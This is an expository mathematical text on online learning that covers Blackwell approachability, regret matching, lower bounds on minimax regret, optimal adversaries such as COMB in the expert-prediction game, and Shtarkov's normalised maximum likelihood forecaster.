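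Abernethy and colleagues prove that the conditions are equivalent. Suppose the response condition holds and, for any direction u, consider the zero-sum game in which the learner tries to minimize u · r(x, y). A learner who sees y first can keep this value at or below h(u) by putting the payoff in S. By the minimax theorem, a learner who moves first can also keep it at or below h(u), which is the halfspace condition.

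Now suppose the response condition fails, so that for some action y\* no x puts the payoff in S. The payoffs r(x, y\*) over all x form a convex set disjoint from S, and a hyperplane separates the two sets. The opponent can reply with y\*, so the learner cannot force the payoff onto the side containing S, and the halfspace condition fails too. The conditions are also necessary, because an opponent who plays y\* in every round keeps the average payoff in that convex set, at a fixed minimum distance from S.

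### The algorithm

Blackwell's algorithm applies the halfspace condition in whichever direction the average currently misses the target. After round t, the learner does the following.

1. Compute the average payoff A_t. If it lies in S, play any action.
2. Otherwise find C_t, the point of S closest to A_t, and the direction u_t = A_t − C_t.
3. Play an action x for which u_t · r(x, y) ≤ u_t · C_t for every y.

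The hyperplane through C_t perpendicular to u_t has S on one side and A_t on the other. Step 3 puts the next payoff on the same side as S or on the hyperplane. A suitable action exists because C_t is the point of S furthest in the direction u_t, so u_t · C_t = h(u_t). To find the action, the learner solves a zero-sum game with scalar payoffs, which is a linear program when both players have finitely many moves. In the diagonal game, this procedure plays 0 when ahead and 1 when behind.

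The next payoff may lie far from S in some other direction, and the learner then corrects for this in later rounds.

### Proof of the rate

Let d_t be the distance from A_t to S, and let K be the largest distance between a possible payoff and a point of S. (If S is unbounded, the learner can cut it down to the part that payoffs can reach.) The new average satisfies (t + 1)A_{t+1} = tA_t + r_{t+1}. Since C_t is in S, the distance d_{t+1} is at most the distance from A_{t+1} to C_t. Multiplying by t + 1 and squaring gives

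(t + 1)² d_{t+1}² ≤ |t(A_t − C_t) + (r_{t+1} − C_t)|²

= t² d_t² + 2t(A_t − C_t) · (r_{t+1} − C_t) + |r_{t+1} − C_t|².

Step 3 makes the middle term zero or negative, and the last term is at most K². When A_t already lies in S, the middle term is zero whatever the learner plays. The quantity t²d_t² therefore rises by at most K² per round, so after T rounds T²d_T² ≤ TK², and

d_T ≤ K/√T.

The square root comes from the Pythagorean theorem. The angle between the accumulated error t(A_t − C_t) and the new error r_{t+1} − C_t is at least 90 degrees, so the squared length of their sum is at most the sum of their squared lengths. If the two errors could point the same way, their lengths would add and the average would never get closer to the target set.

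The payoffs in this proof are expectations over the learner's random draw. When the learner draws a single move each round, the realised average differs from A_T by order 1/√T, so the rate stays the same. Shimkin also shows that Blackwell's algorithm converges faster, at a rate of order (ln T)/T, when the target is bounded and has a smooth boundary, such as a ball. The faster rate holds only for expected payoffs, since random draws again add a term of order 1/√T. The result also does not cover targets with corners, such as the one regret requires.

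### Regret matching

To obtain a regret procedure, let the payoff in round t be the vector of that round's regrets. Its component for expert i is

g_t(i) = Σ_j p_t(j) ℓ_t(j) − ℓ_t(i),

the learner's expected loss minus the expert's loss. Adding up these components over the rounds gives R(i), the learner's total regret against expert i. The target is the *nonpositive orthant*, the set of vectors with no positive component. The average payoff lies in this set exactly when no expert has done better than the learner.

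The response condition holds because a learner who knew the losses, or their expected values, could put all its probability on the expert with the smallest loss, and then no component would be positive. This makes the orthant approachable, so some procedure has vanishing regret per round.

The algorithm shows how to play. The closest point of the orthant to the regret vector replaces every positive component by zero, so the direction u consists of the positive parts of the regrets, R⁺(i) = max(R(i), 0). The learner needs probabilities p for which

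Σ_i R⁺(i) [Σ_j p(j) ℓ(j) − ℓ(i)] ≤ 0

whatever the losses. Let Z be the sum of all the R⁺(i). The left side equals Σ_i [Z p(i) − R⁺(i)] ℓ(i), and choosing p(i) = R⁺(i)/Z makes every bracket zero. No other choice works, since any other distribution would make some bracket positive, and the opponent could put loss on that expert alone.

The player therefore follows each expert with probability proportional to its positive regret. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) introduced *regret matching* under that name in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. Their main procedure measures regret relative to the player's last action, and the version here is a simpler variant from the same paper.

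Suppose the regrets against two experts are 3 and 1. The learner follows the experts with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. The table shows what happens if exactly one of them then loses 1.

| Losses | Learner's expected loss | Changes in regret | New regrets | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.75 | −0.25, +0.75 | 2.75, 1.75 | 0.61, 0.39 |
| 0, 1 | 0.25 | +0.25, −0.75 | 3.25, 0.25 | 0.93, 0.07 |

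In both cases the change is perpendicular to the old regret vector. With losses (1, 0), for example, their dot product is 3 × (−0.25) + 1 × 0.75 = 0. The squared length of the regret vector rises from 10 to 10.625 either way, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one expert over the other.

Regret matching has no learning rate, and the learner does not need to know the horizon. Multiplying all losses by the same positive constant leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the learner does not need to know the range of the losses either. An expert that has done no better than the learner gets probability zero as long as some other expert has positive regret, whereas exponential weights gives every expert positive probability. If no regret is positive, as before the first round, the learner may play anything.

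Hart and Mas-Colell compute the regrets from the actions actually drawn and prove that the procedure is Hannan consistent. They also note that in general the expected regret per round cannot fall faster than 1/√T, because even opponents who repeat the same mixed action cause fluctuations of that order, by the central limit theorem.

### Why the bound is larger than for exponential weights

The sum of any two points in the orthant is also in the orthant, which shortens the proof of the rate. The learner can therefore work with total regrets, and K becomes the greatest length of a single round's regret vector. Each of that vector's N components lies between −1 and 1, so its squared length is at most N. The Euclidean length of the positive regrets is then at most √(TN), and no single regret can exceed that.

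For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 316 for regret matching and 107 for exponential weights. With 1,000 experts the bounds are 3,162 and 186, and with a million experts the bound for regret matching exceeds the largest possible loss. Regret matching can do much better than its bound. Take the alternating sequence on which following the leader does badly, and suppose regret matching splits evenly in the first round. After that, the two experts' regrets never differ by more than half a point, so the probabilities move towards an even split as both regrets grow. The regret after 10,000 rounds is about 50, compared with 30 for tuned exponential weights.

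The guarantees differ because of how the proof measures distance. The goal is to bound the learner's largest regret, but the proof bounds the Euclidean length of the whole regret vector. A vector with ten regrets of 100 has about the same length as one with a single regret of 316 and nine of zero. A length bound that allows the first vector must also allow the second, even if the opponent can only produce the first. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability*, credit several earlier papers with tracing this gap to the Euclidean norm. The remedy is to measure distance by the largest component, called the sup norm.

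The sup norm has corners, where the direction to steer in changes abruptly. A smooth substitute is

Φ(R) = (1/η) ln Σ_i exp(ηR(i)),

which lies between the largest regret and that regret plus (ln N)/η. Its slope with respect to R(i) is proportional to exp(ηR(i)), so the learner now plays in proportion to these exponentials instead of the positive regrets. Each R(i) is the learner's total loss minus expert i's total loss, and the learner's total cancels when the probabilities are normalised. What remains is exp(−η times the expert's loss), which is exponential weights.

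Φ equals the learner's total loss plus 1/η times the logarithm of the experts' total weight, so the earlier proof for exponential weights applies and gives the same bound of 107. The squared Euclidean length can grow by an amount proportional to N, the number of experts, in a single round, whereas with Φ, N matters only through the starting value, (ln N)/η.

### Equivalence with online linear optimisation

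Regret minimisation is thus a special case of approachability. Abernethy and colleagues prove that approachability can also be reduced to a general form of regret minimisation called *online linear optimisation*. In each round the learner picks a point x_t from a bounded convex set, then sees a loss vector f_t and incurs a loss of f_t · x_t. The comparison class consists of the strategies that play the same point in every round. If the points are probability distributions over experts, this is the problem of following experts. Kalai and Vempala's route-choice problem has the same form if the driver may randomise over routes.

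*From approachability to low regret.* We can use a procedure for approaching sets to get low regret in a linear optimisation problem. Let the payoff be the vector (f · x, −f), and let the target be the set of vectors whose inner product with (1, x′) is at most zero for every allowed point x′. For the payoff, this inner product is f · x − f · x′, which is the round's regret against x′. An average payoff in the target therefore means no regret against any fixed point. The response condition holds because a learner who knew f could choose the point that minimises f · x. If the average payoff is within a distance D of the target, regret per round is at most (1 + B)D, where B is the greatest length of an allowed point.

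*From low regret to approachability.* The reverse construction rests on a formula for distance, which Shimkin uses in the form

d_T = max over |w| ≤ 1 of [w · A_T − h(w)].

For each unit vector w, the bracket is how far the average A_T extends beyond S in the direction w. The distance from A_T to S is the largest such amount, or zero if A_T is in S. So the distance is the average score of the best fixed direction in hindsight, and a regret-minimising procedure can compete with that direction. The learner runs the following loop.

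1. Ask the regret-minimising procedure for a vector w_t.
2. Play an action x_t for which w_t · r(x_t, y) ≤ h(w_t) for every y. The halfspace condition guarantees that one exists.
3. Observe the payoff r_t and credit the procedure with the score w_t · r_t − h(w_t).

By step 2, the procedure's score is never positive. The best fixed vector's total score is the procedure's total score plus the procedure's regret, so d_T is at most that regret divided by T.

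Abernethy and colleagues first do this for cones, then extend it to other convex sets by adding a dimension, which increases the bound by a factor that depends on the size of S. Shimkin's version, given here, avoids the extra dimension but needs a procedure that handles convex as well as linear scores.

In practice, the reduction lets the learner choose the regret-minimising procedure. With gradient descent, the learner moves w_t a small step along r_t − s_t, where s_t is the point of S furthest in the direction w_t, and shortens the result if its length exceeds 1. This avoids projecting onto S, which helps when S is easy to maximise over but hard to project onto. Shimkin's bound for this method is 4√2 (about 5.7) times the bound K/√T for Blackwell's algorithm. Abernethy and colleagues used the reduction to build the first computationally efficient procedure for calibrated forecasting.

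Blackwell's algorithm also fits the loop. The direction from S to the current average is the fixed direction that would have scored best so far, so the algorithm chooses directions by following the leader. That rule can have large regret even when the average payoff approaches the target. In an example from Shimkin, the payoffs are single numbers, −1, 2, −2, 2 and so on, and the target is zero. The sign of the average flips after every round, so each payoff has the opposite sign to the direction just chosen, and the regret of the directions is about 2 per round. The average payoff after T rounds is still within 1/T of zero.

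Shimkin resolves the conflict by shortening the vectors w_t when the average is close to the target. This smooths the changes enough to make the regret small. The shortening doesn't affect the learner's actions, because step 2 depends only on the direction of w_t.

### What the reduction can lose

As the example illustrates, low regret in choosing directions is sufficient but not necessary for approaching the target. Dann and colleagues show how much the best possible rates for the two problems can differ.

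Their counterexample has N experts and one extra action with no requirement attached to it. For each expert i, the requirement is

Σ_j p(j) [ℓ(j) − ℓ(i)] ≤ 0 on average,

where the sum runs over the N experts only. It limits the regret from the probability that the learner gives to the experts. A learner who always plays the extra action gives them none, so every sum is zero and the average payoff lies exactly in the target after every round. The best possible rate of convergence is therefore zero error, immediately.

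The reduction replaces this trivial problem with a hard one. It needs a procedure that chooses among the N requirements and has low regret for every possible pair of a learner's action p and a loss vector ℓ, including pairs in which p is spread evenly over the N experts. On those pairs, the task is the ordinary problem with N experts, where every procedure has regret of order √(T ln N) on some sequence. The best bound from the reduction is therefore of order √(ln N / T), even though the true distance is zero. The reduction does not use the fact that the learner chooses p and would never spread it over the experts.

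Dann and colleagues perturb the example so that no action satisfies everything, which answers the objection that it is degenerate, and the ratio between the two rates can still be arbitrarily large. The equivalence thus holds for whether the learner can succeed and for a rate of order 1/√T, but a lower bound on regret in the reduced problem implies nothing about the original problem.

They also find a reduction that preserves the best rate exactly. Its comparators are transformations of the learner's action, and they may produce points that the learner is not allowed to play. Ordinary regret is the case in which every transformation is constant. Some of these more general problems cannot be translated linearly into a standard regret problem, which suggests that approachability is more expressive than standard regret.

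### Several requirements at once

For a single loss and a list of experts, exponential weights is simpler than approachability and has a smaller regret bound than regret matching. Approachability is the better tool when the learner must satisfy several requirements and cannot trade one off against another. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about calibration and learning with several objectives.

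Suppose a shop decides each morning whether to stock one crate of perishable goods, and demand turns out to be a fraction y of the crate. The shop wastes 1 − y if it stocks the crate and leaves demand of y unmet if it doesn't. The owner wants average waste and average unmet demand each to be at most a quarter of a crate.

Minimizing ordinary regret does not guarantee this. Suppose the loss is waste plus unmet demand, and the experts are "always stock" and "never stock". If demand averages half a crate per day, both experts have an average daily loss of 1/2. A shop that always stocks then has zero regret, but its average waste is twice the limit.

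Let x be the probability of stocking the crate. Expected waste is x(1 − y), and expected unmet demand is (1 − x)y. No fixed x meets both limits for every y, because a day without demand requires x ≤ 1/4 and a day with full demand requires x ≥ 3/4. The response condition is weaker because x may depend on y. For a known y, the shop needs an x between 1 − 1/(4y) and 1/(4(1 − y)), and such an x exists because y(1 − y) is never more than 1/4. The two limits are therefore approachable together.

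Under Blackwell's algorithm, the shop stocks the crate with probability b/(a + b), where a is the amount by which average waste exceeds 1/4 and b is the amount by which average unmet demand exceeds 1/4. Either amount counts as zero when the average is within its limit. If waste is over by 0.03 and unmet demand by 0.01, the probability is 1/4. A single day's payoff vector has length at most 0.79, so after 1,000 days neither average exceeds 0.275, apart from random variation in the shop's own draws.

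The response condition fails when the limits are too strict. If the owner lowers both to 0.2, then for y = 1/2 the shop would need x ≤ 0.4 and x ≥ 0.6 at once. By the theorem, no procedure can guarantee both limits, however long it runs.

Approachability can also keep regret especially low against a chosen comparator. The learner multiplies its regret against each expert i by a weight w(i) and requires the weighted regrets to be small. Blackwell's algorithm then follows expert i with probability proportional to w(i)² R⁺(i). With regrets 3 and 1 and weights 1 and 2, the probabilities are 3/7 and 4/7 instead of 3/4 and 1/4. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, giving one expert a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1 lowers the regret bound against the favoured expert from 316 to 141 and raises the other bounds to 424. Dann and colleagues show that for three actions with weights 1, 2 and 3,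 no linear change of variables turns this problem into one of ordinary regret.

The extra generality requires more computation. In each round the learner must find a direction and then solve a zero-sum game, and either step may be slow for complicated targets.

### Opponents that restrict themselves

Blackwell's theorem concerns the worst opponent. If demand at the shop never fell below 0.73 of a crate, y(1 − y) would stay below 0.2, so limits of 0.2 would be feasible, and an owner who knew this could plan for it. The goal of *opportunistic approachability* is a procedure that benefits from such a restriction without knowing of it in advance.

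The learner starts with a response function that gives a desired action x\*(y) for each opponent action y. For the shop, this could be the stocking probability that comes closest to meeting both limits. If the opponent plays only actions in a convex set Q, the target S(Q) is the smallest convex set containing the payoffs r(x\*(y), y) for all y in Q. A smaller Q gives a smaller target. The learner must approach S(Q) whatever Q turns out to be.

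Blackwell's algorithm does not do this directly, because the learner must know which halfspaces contain the target, and that depends on Q. Bernstein and co-authors introduced the problem in 2014 and solved it by having the learner respond to calibrated forecasts of the opponent's actions. With standard forecasting methods, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy and the amount of computation both grow exponentially with the dimension of the opponent's action set.

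*Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (Marinov, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that does not use the forecasts. It divides the T rounds into equal-length epochs and uses two regret-minimising procedures.

1. At the start of an epoch, the outer procedure picks a direction in which the average payoff may be too far from the target.
2. During the epoch, the inner procedure chooses the learner's actions so as to keep the payoff low in that direction.
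3. At the end, the learner averages the opponent's actions over the epoch and computes the payoff that the desired response to this average would have earned.
4. The outer procedure uses the gap between the actual average payoff and this reference payoff to choose the next direction.

The average of the opponent's actions lies in Q because Q is convex, so the reference payoff lies in S(Q) even though the learner does not know Q. Over the epoch, the best fixed action does at least as well in the chosen direction as the desired response does. The inner procedure does nearly as well as that action, falling short by at most its regret. The outer procedure keeps the payoff from staying too far out in any direction it has neglected.

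The distance from S(Q) is at most the sum of the two procedures' average regrets. The inner average falls as one over the square root of the epoch length, and the outer one as one over the square root of the number of epochs. For 10,000 rounds, the two are balanced at about 100 epochs of 100 rounds each, ignoring constants and the dimension. The overall rate is therefore T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, which is slower than the usual 1/√T. However, the exponent does not worsen with the dimension, and the computation is efficient when the learner can easily project onto its action set and evaluate the response function.

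Marinov and colleagues also give a version with the rate T^(−1/3), which may need computing time exponential in the dimension of the learner's action set. The error must depend on dimension to some extent. In their example, the opponent moves along a new coordinate in every round, with a random sign the learner cannot predict. After one round per coordinate, the learner's expected average payoff is still 0, while the target is 1.

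Another variant lets the opponent leave Q in a small fraction ε of the rounds. The guarantee then has an extra error that grows like the cube root of ε, and the algorithm generally needs time exponential in the dimension of the payoff. When the opponent always stays in Q and its action set has at most two dimensions, an efficient algorithm achieves the full rate of 1/√T. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve this rate in higher dimensions is an open problem.

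## How small regret can be made: lower bounds and exact minimax play

For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, exponential weights guarantee a regret of at most 107, so the minimax regret V_T is no more than that. To prove a lower bound on V_T, we need an adversary against which every learner does badly. When there are many experts, an adversary who tosses coins is nearly the worst possible.

### The coin-flip lower bound

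Suppose the adversary tosses a separate fair coin for every expert in every round and sets the loss to 0 for heads and 1 for tails. Whatever probabilities the learner picks, its expected loss is 1/2 per round and T/2 over T rounds. Each expert's expected total loss is also T/2, but regret compares the learner with whichever of the N experts has the smallest total loss, and the expected value of that smallest loss is below T/2.

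An expert's total loss has mean T/2 and standard deviation √T/2, so it equals T/2 − (√T/2)Z_i, where Z_i has mean 0 and variance 1. Averaged over the coins,

expected regret = T/2 − E[min_i L(i)] = (√T/2) E[max_i Z_i].

If N stays fixed while T grows, the central limit theorem turns the Z_i into independent standard normal variables. The expected maximum of N such variables is at most √(2 ln N). To see that it comes close to this for large N, take a number c just below 1 and the level a = c√(2 ln N). One variable exceeds a with a probability q of about exp(−a²/2)/(a√(2π)), which is N^(−c²)/(a√(2π)). The expected number of experts above the level, Nq, grows without limit, because N^(1−c²) outgrows a. The chance that no expert exceeds the level is (1 − q)^N ≤ exp(−Nq), which goes to zero, and these rare cases lower the expected maximum by less than 1/2. The expected maximum is therefore at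 least about c√(2 ln N) for every c below 1, and

expected regret ≈ (√T/2) √(2 ln N) = √(T ln N / 2).

This is an average over coin sequences, so for every learner an oblivious adversary can choose a fixed sequence with regret at least that large.

The lower bound has the same leading term as the upper bound for exponential weights, so exponential weights are optimal to leading order when T and N are both large. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, remarks that such a close match is extremely rare. T must also be large relative to ln N. With ten rounds and a million experts, on average nearly a thousand experts have no loss when the losses are fair coin flips. The regret is then 5, while the formula gives 8.3. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) gives an explicit bound for finite T and N that recovers the constant 1/√2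 in the limit.

The two bounds approach each other slowly as the number of experts N grows. Over 10,000 rounds, the coins force a regret of about 77 with ten experts, 162 with a thousand and 243 with a million, compared with upper bounds of 107, 186 and 263. For a small fixed N, the gap never closes however long the game lasts, so finding the exact minimax regret requires a different analysis.

### Two experts

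With two experts, independent coins give both experts the same loss in about half of the rounds, which leaves the difference between their totals unchanged. The adversary does better by flipping a single coin each round to decide which expert errs. The better expert's total loss is then T/2 minus half the distance between the two totals. That distance is the absolute value of a random walk of T steps, each +1 or −1, and averages about √(2T/π). Every learner still loses T/2 on average, so the expected regret is about √(T/(2π)). Over 10,000 rounds this is 39.9, compared with 28.2 for independent coins.

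Thomas Cover's 1965 solution of the two-expert game shows that the learner can keep the regret to exactly this amount. The learner follows each expert with probability equal to that expert's chance of finishing ahead if fair coin flips decided every round after the current one, with ties counting half.

To prove this, let d be expert 1's total loss minus expert 2's, and let F_n(d) be half the expected distance between the totals at the end, if d is the present difference and coins decide the remaining n rounds. Now track the quantity

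G = (learner's expected loss so far) − (average of the two experts' losses so far) + F_n(d).

At the start G equals F_T(0). At the end it equals the regret, because the smaller of two numbers is their average minus half their distance. Let p be the probability of following expert 1. If expert 1 errs, the first two terms rise by p − 1/2 and the last becomes F_{n−1}(d + 1). If expert 2 errs, they rise by 1/2 − p and the last becomes F_{n−1}(d − 1). Since F_n(d) is the average of these two later values, the choice

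p = 1/2 − [F_{n−1}(d + 1) − F_{n−1}(d − 1)]/2

leaves G unchanged either way, and this p is the chance that expert 1 finishes ahead. If both experts lose the same amount, G cannot rise, because F shrinks or stays the same when fewer rounds remain. The regret is therefore at most F_T(0) on every sequence, which for a game of four rounds is exactly 3/4.

Suppose one of two experts has made 50 fewer errors than the other in a game of 10,000 rounds. Cover's learner follows the leader with probability 0.69 if 9,900 rounds remain, 0.76 if 5,000 remain, and almost 1 if only 100 remain, since the other expert then has practically no chance of catching up. Tuned exponential weights give 0.76 at all three points because their learning rate is the same however many rounds remain.

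### A game with a random end

Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, also study a game with no fixed number of rounds. Before each round, the game ends with probability δ, so it lasts about 1/δ rounds on average. The chance that a trailing expert will catch up then depends only on the current standings, which makes exact solutions easier to find.

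For two experts, the learner uses the same rule as before, except that the number of remaining rounds is random. If one expert leads by g errors and δ is small, the other finishes ahead with probability about (1/2) exp(−g√(2δ)). With δ = 1/10,000 and a lead of 50, the learner follows the leader with probability 0.75, however long the game has lasted.

For small δ, the minimax regret is a constant times 1/√δ. The table lists the constants for games that start with all experts tied. For comparison, exponential weights with the best fixed learning rate guarantee regret of at most √(ln N / 2) times 1/√δ.

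| Experts | Exact constant | Decimal value | Exponential-weights bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | √2/4 | 0.354 | 0.589 |
| 3 | √2/3 | 0.471 | 0.741 |
| 4 | π/(4√2) | 0.555 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 45π²/(512√2) | 0.613 | 0.897 |

The last column overstates how far exponential weights are from optimal. Gravin, Peres and Sivan show in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016) that for two experts the best procedure in this family has a worst-case regret of exactly 0.391/√δ. That is 11% above the minimax value, while the bound is 67% above it.

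### The COMB adversary

Gravin, Peres and Sivan found that with more than two experts, an optimal adversary is balanced, meaning that in every round all experts have the same expected loss, regardless of their past losses. The learner's probabilities then have no effect on its expected loss, as with the coins. The adversary only has to choose how to correlate the experts' losses so that the best expert ends up as far ahead as possible.

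For three experts, they proved that an adversary strategy they named COMB is optimal. The adversary ranks the experts from best to worst record, then flips a fair coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked experts have loss 1. The others have loss 0. Neighbours in the ranking always have different losses, so the gap between first and second place changes in every round. For two experts, COMB is the single coin flip of the previous example.

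Gravin, Peres and Sivan conjectured that COMB is asymptotically optimal for any number of experts. They also calculated the four-expert value that this would imply, which is the π/(4√2) in the table. Their proof for three experts relied on guessing that the value is a sum of exponentials, but that guess fails for four or more experts.

### The differential equation

Drenska and Kohn (2019), in *Prediction with Expert Advice*, replaced the guess with a systematic method. Let x(i) be the learner's regret against expert i so far, and let V(x) be the expected final regret if both sides play optimally from there. In each round the adversary picks a set J of experts that have loss 0, and all the others have loss 1. If p(J) is the probability that the learner has put on J, its regret rises by 1 − p(J) against members of J and falls by p(J) against the rest. The value therefore satisfies

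V(x) = δ max_i x(i) + (1 − δ) min_p max E[V(x + e_J) − p(J)],

where e_J has a 1 for each member of J and a 0 elsewhere, and the maximum is over the adversary's ways of randomising J.

For small δ, regrets are of order 1/√δ, so we measure them in that unit and let u be the value function in the new units. One round then moves the state by only √δ, and a Taylor expansion of u separates two effects of very different size.

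The larger effect, of order √δ, is the slope of u along e_J minus p(J). If the learner puts too little probability on some set J, the adversary can gain the difference by choosing J, and if the learner puts too much, the adversary can choose the complement. Repeated over 1/δ rounds, either mistake would add more regret than the entire value of the game. The learner must therefore follow expert i with probability ∂u/∂x(i), so its strategy is the gradient of u. The gradient is a valid probability distribution because no slope is negative and the slopes sum to 1, since raising all regrets by the same amount raises u by that amount.

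What remains is the second-order effect, which only the adversary controls. In the limit,

u(x) − (1/2) max_v D_v² u(x) = max_i x(i),

where v runs over all vectors of zeros and ones and D_v² u is the second derivative of u in the direction v. The adversary looks for the direction in which u curves most, because random movement raises the average of a convex function in proportion to its curvature. A vector and its complement have the same curvature. The adversary's move thus amounts to splitting the experts into two groups and tossing a coin between them, as in COMB.

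With two experts, symmetry implies that u is the larger regret plus some function h of the gap g between the two regrets. The only useful split separates the experts, so the equation becomes h = h″/2. Its bounded solution is a multiple of exp(−√2 g). Both slopes of u must be 1/2 when the experts are tied, so the multiple is 1/(2√2), about 0.354.

When the adversary has an optimal strategy, the slope ∂u/∂x(i) is the probability that expert i is leading when the game ends under that strategy. This is because raising the regret against expert i by a tiny amount raises the final maximum only if expert i finishes first. Cover's rule for two experts is an example.

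Drenska and Kohn proved that the rescaled value of the game converges to the solution of this equation and solved it for three experts. Bayraktar, Ekren and Yili Zhang solved the four-expert case in 2020 and confirmed that COMB is optimal there.

### Five experts and more

Numerical work cast doubt on the conjecture for larger N. Zachary Chase found in 2019 that another rank-based strategy seemed to beat COMB with five experts. Calder, Drenska and Mosaphir later solved the equation numerically for up to ten experts and reached the same conclusion.

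A split can be written as a string of zeros and ones, ordered from the best-placed expert to the worst. COMB for five experts is 10101. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, proved that the optimal split is 10100, whatever the standings. The two strategies differ only in how they group the last-place expert. COMB puts it with ranks 1 and 3, and the optimal adversary puts it with ranks 2 and 4.

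Calder and Drenska also found that COMB is still optimal exactly when the top two experts are tied and the third and fourth are tied. Relabeling the tied experts then makes the two splits the same. At all other standings, COMB has strictly less curvature. The set where COMB is optimal is a three-dimensional subset of a five-dimensional space, so it has zero volume.

The five-expert formula has a different expression in each of three regions of the space of standings. To show that no other split does better, Calder and Drenska had to prove 21 inequalities in one variable, which they did with exact rational arithmetic and then verified in the proof assistant Lean. Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos (2026), in *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping*, reached the same solution independently. They modelled the gaps between the ranked experts as a Brownian motion that reflects whenever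 two experts are tied, and gave a proof that readers can check without a computer.

Calder and Drenska (2026) proved in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* that, with six or more experts, no fixed split of the ranks is optimal at all standings. They ruled out the candidate splits in stages.

1. Experts who are very far behind hardly affect the game. The first five digits of an optimal split must therefore be optimal for five experts, and only 10100 is (apart from its complement, which is the same split).
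2. When one expert is far ahead, an optimal split can place at most one other expert in the leader's group. Only 10100…0 is left.
3. If this split were optimal everywhere, then with three experts tied for the lead and the others tied behind them, the value would have to curve more than the equation allows.

Choosing among several splits at random with fixed probabilities does not help, and neither does changing the split according to the time left. The optimal adversary's strategy must depend on the sizes of the gaps, and nobody has yet described it.

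The learner's optimal strategy for six or more experts is known only in part. Suppose one of six experts leads five tied experts by a large number of rounds g. Calder and Drenska's formula then gives each trailing expert a probability of about 0.203 exp(−g√(2δ)). For δ = 1/10,000 and a lead of 300, this is roughly 0.3%. Exponential weights, with the learning rate that minimises its regret bound, would give each about 0.001%, so the minimax learner keeps much more probability on experts that have fallen far behind.

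For large N, the minimax regret grows as √(π ln N / 8) / √δ. The bound for exponential weights in the earlier table is 13% higher because it uses the same learning rate for games of every length. With the best rate for each length T, the bound would be √(T ln N / 2), and averaging √T over the random length gives the smaller constant. This proves an upper bound but doesn't give a strategy, since the learner doesn't know the length. According to Calder and Drenska, a recent algorithm by Cai and co-authors attains the constant for large N without knowing the length.

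### Games of known length

For two to five experts, the same random splits are optimal whether the game has a known length or a random one. The minimax regret over T rounds is therefore the constant for the random-length game multiplied by 2/√π (about 1.13) and by √T. For five experts, *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) gives 45π^(3/2)/(256√2) times √T, or about 0.692√T. The table compares these values, for 10,000 rounds, with the regret that two simpler adversaries can force. One decides each expert's loss by an independent coin toss. The other picks a random half of the experts to lose in each round, or as close to half as possible if the number of experts is odd, so that the experts' losses are negatively correlated.

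| Experts | Independent coins | Random halves | Minimax regret | Exponential-weights bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 40 | 40 | 59 |
| 3 | 42 | 49 | 53 | 74 |
| 4 | 51 | 59 | 63 | 83 |
| 5 | 58 | 64 | 69 | 90 |

Most of the adversary's advantage over independent coins comes from the negative correlation, and using the ranking adds 5% to 9% for three to five experts. For ten experts the exact value is unknown, but random halves raise the lower bound from 77 to 81, so the minimax regret lies between about 81 and 107. It is also unknown whether the factor 2/√π holds exactly for any N above five, though the ratio approaches it as N grows.

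### What the results imply for the COMB conjecture

These theorems concern the differential equation, which describes the limit of the game as δ goes to zero. Gravin, Peres and Sivan made their conjecture about the original game, played in whole rounds and starting with all experts tied. That starting point is in the thin set where COMB is optimal. Calder and Drenska therefore point out that their five-expert solution does not by itself refute the conjecture.

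It is probably false for five experts. Under COMB the gap between first and second place moves up or down by one in every round, so over a long game it typically grows to the order of 1/√δ. The standings should then be away from the thin set for nearly all of the game, and COMB loses something at each of those standings. A proof still has to extend this reasoning from the limit to the discrete game.

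Calder and Drenska have announced such a proof for five or more experts. They listed the paper as in preparation on 4 November 2026, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December. Until it does, COMB's failure is proved for the limiting equation but only very likely for the game itself.

### Logarithmic loss

*Logarithmic loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the actual outcome. Under this loss, a general formula gives the exact minimax strategy for any comparison class and any horizon, as long as the minimax regret is finite. The learner's total loss on a sequence y is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability that its forecasts jointly assign to y. A strategy for T rounds is therefore the same thing as a probability distribution over sequences of length T.

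Let M(y) be the largest probability that any expert in the class assigns to y. The regret on y is ln[M(y)/p(y)]. To keep the largest of these ratios as small as possible, the learner should make them all equal, which means choosing p proportional to M:

p\*(y) = M(y)/S, where S = Σ_y M(y).

The regret is then ln S on every sequence. Any other strategy has a larger worst-case regret. Its probabilities also sum to 1, so it must give some sequence a smaller probability than p\* does, and its regret on that sequence exceeds ln S. Yuri Shtarkov published this result in 1987. *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2001) calls p\* the *normalised maximum likelihood* distribution, because M(y) is the likelihood of the best-fitting expert.

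Suppose a coin is tossed twice, and the class contains one expert for each probability of heads from 0 to 1. The best expert for two heads sets the probability of heads to 1, so it gives that sequence a probability of 1. For one head and one tail in a given order, the best expert sets the probability of heads to 1/2 and gives the sequence a probability of 1/4.

| Sequence | Best expert's probability | Shtarkov's forecaster | Uniform prior |
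|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| Tails, tails | 1 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

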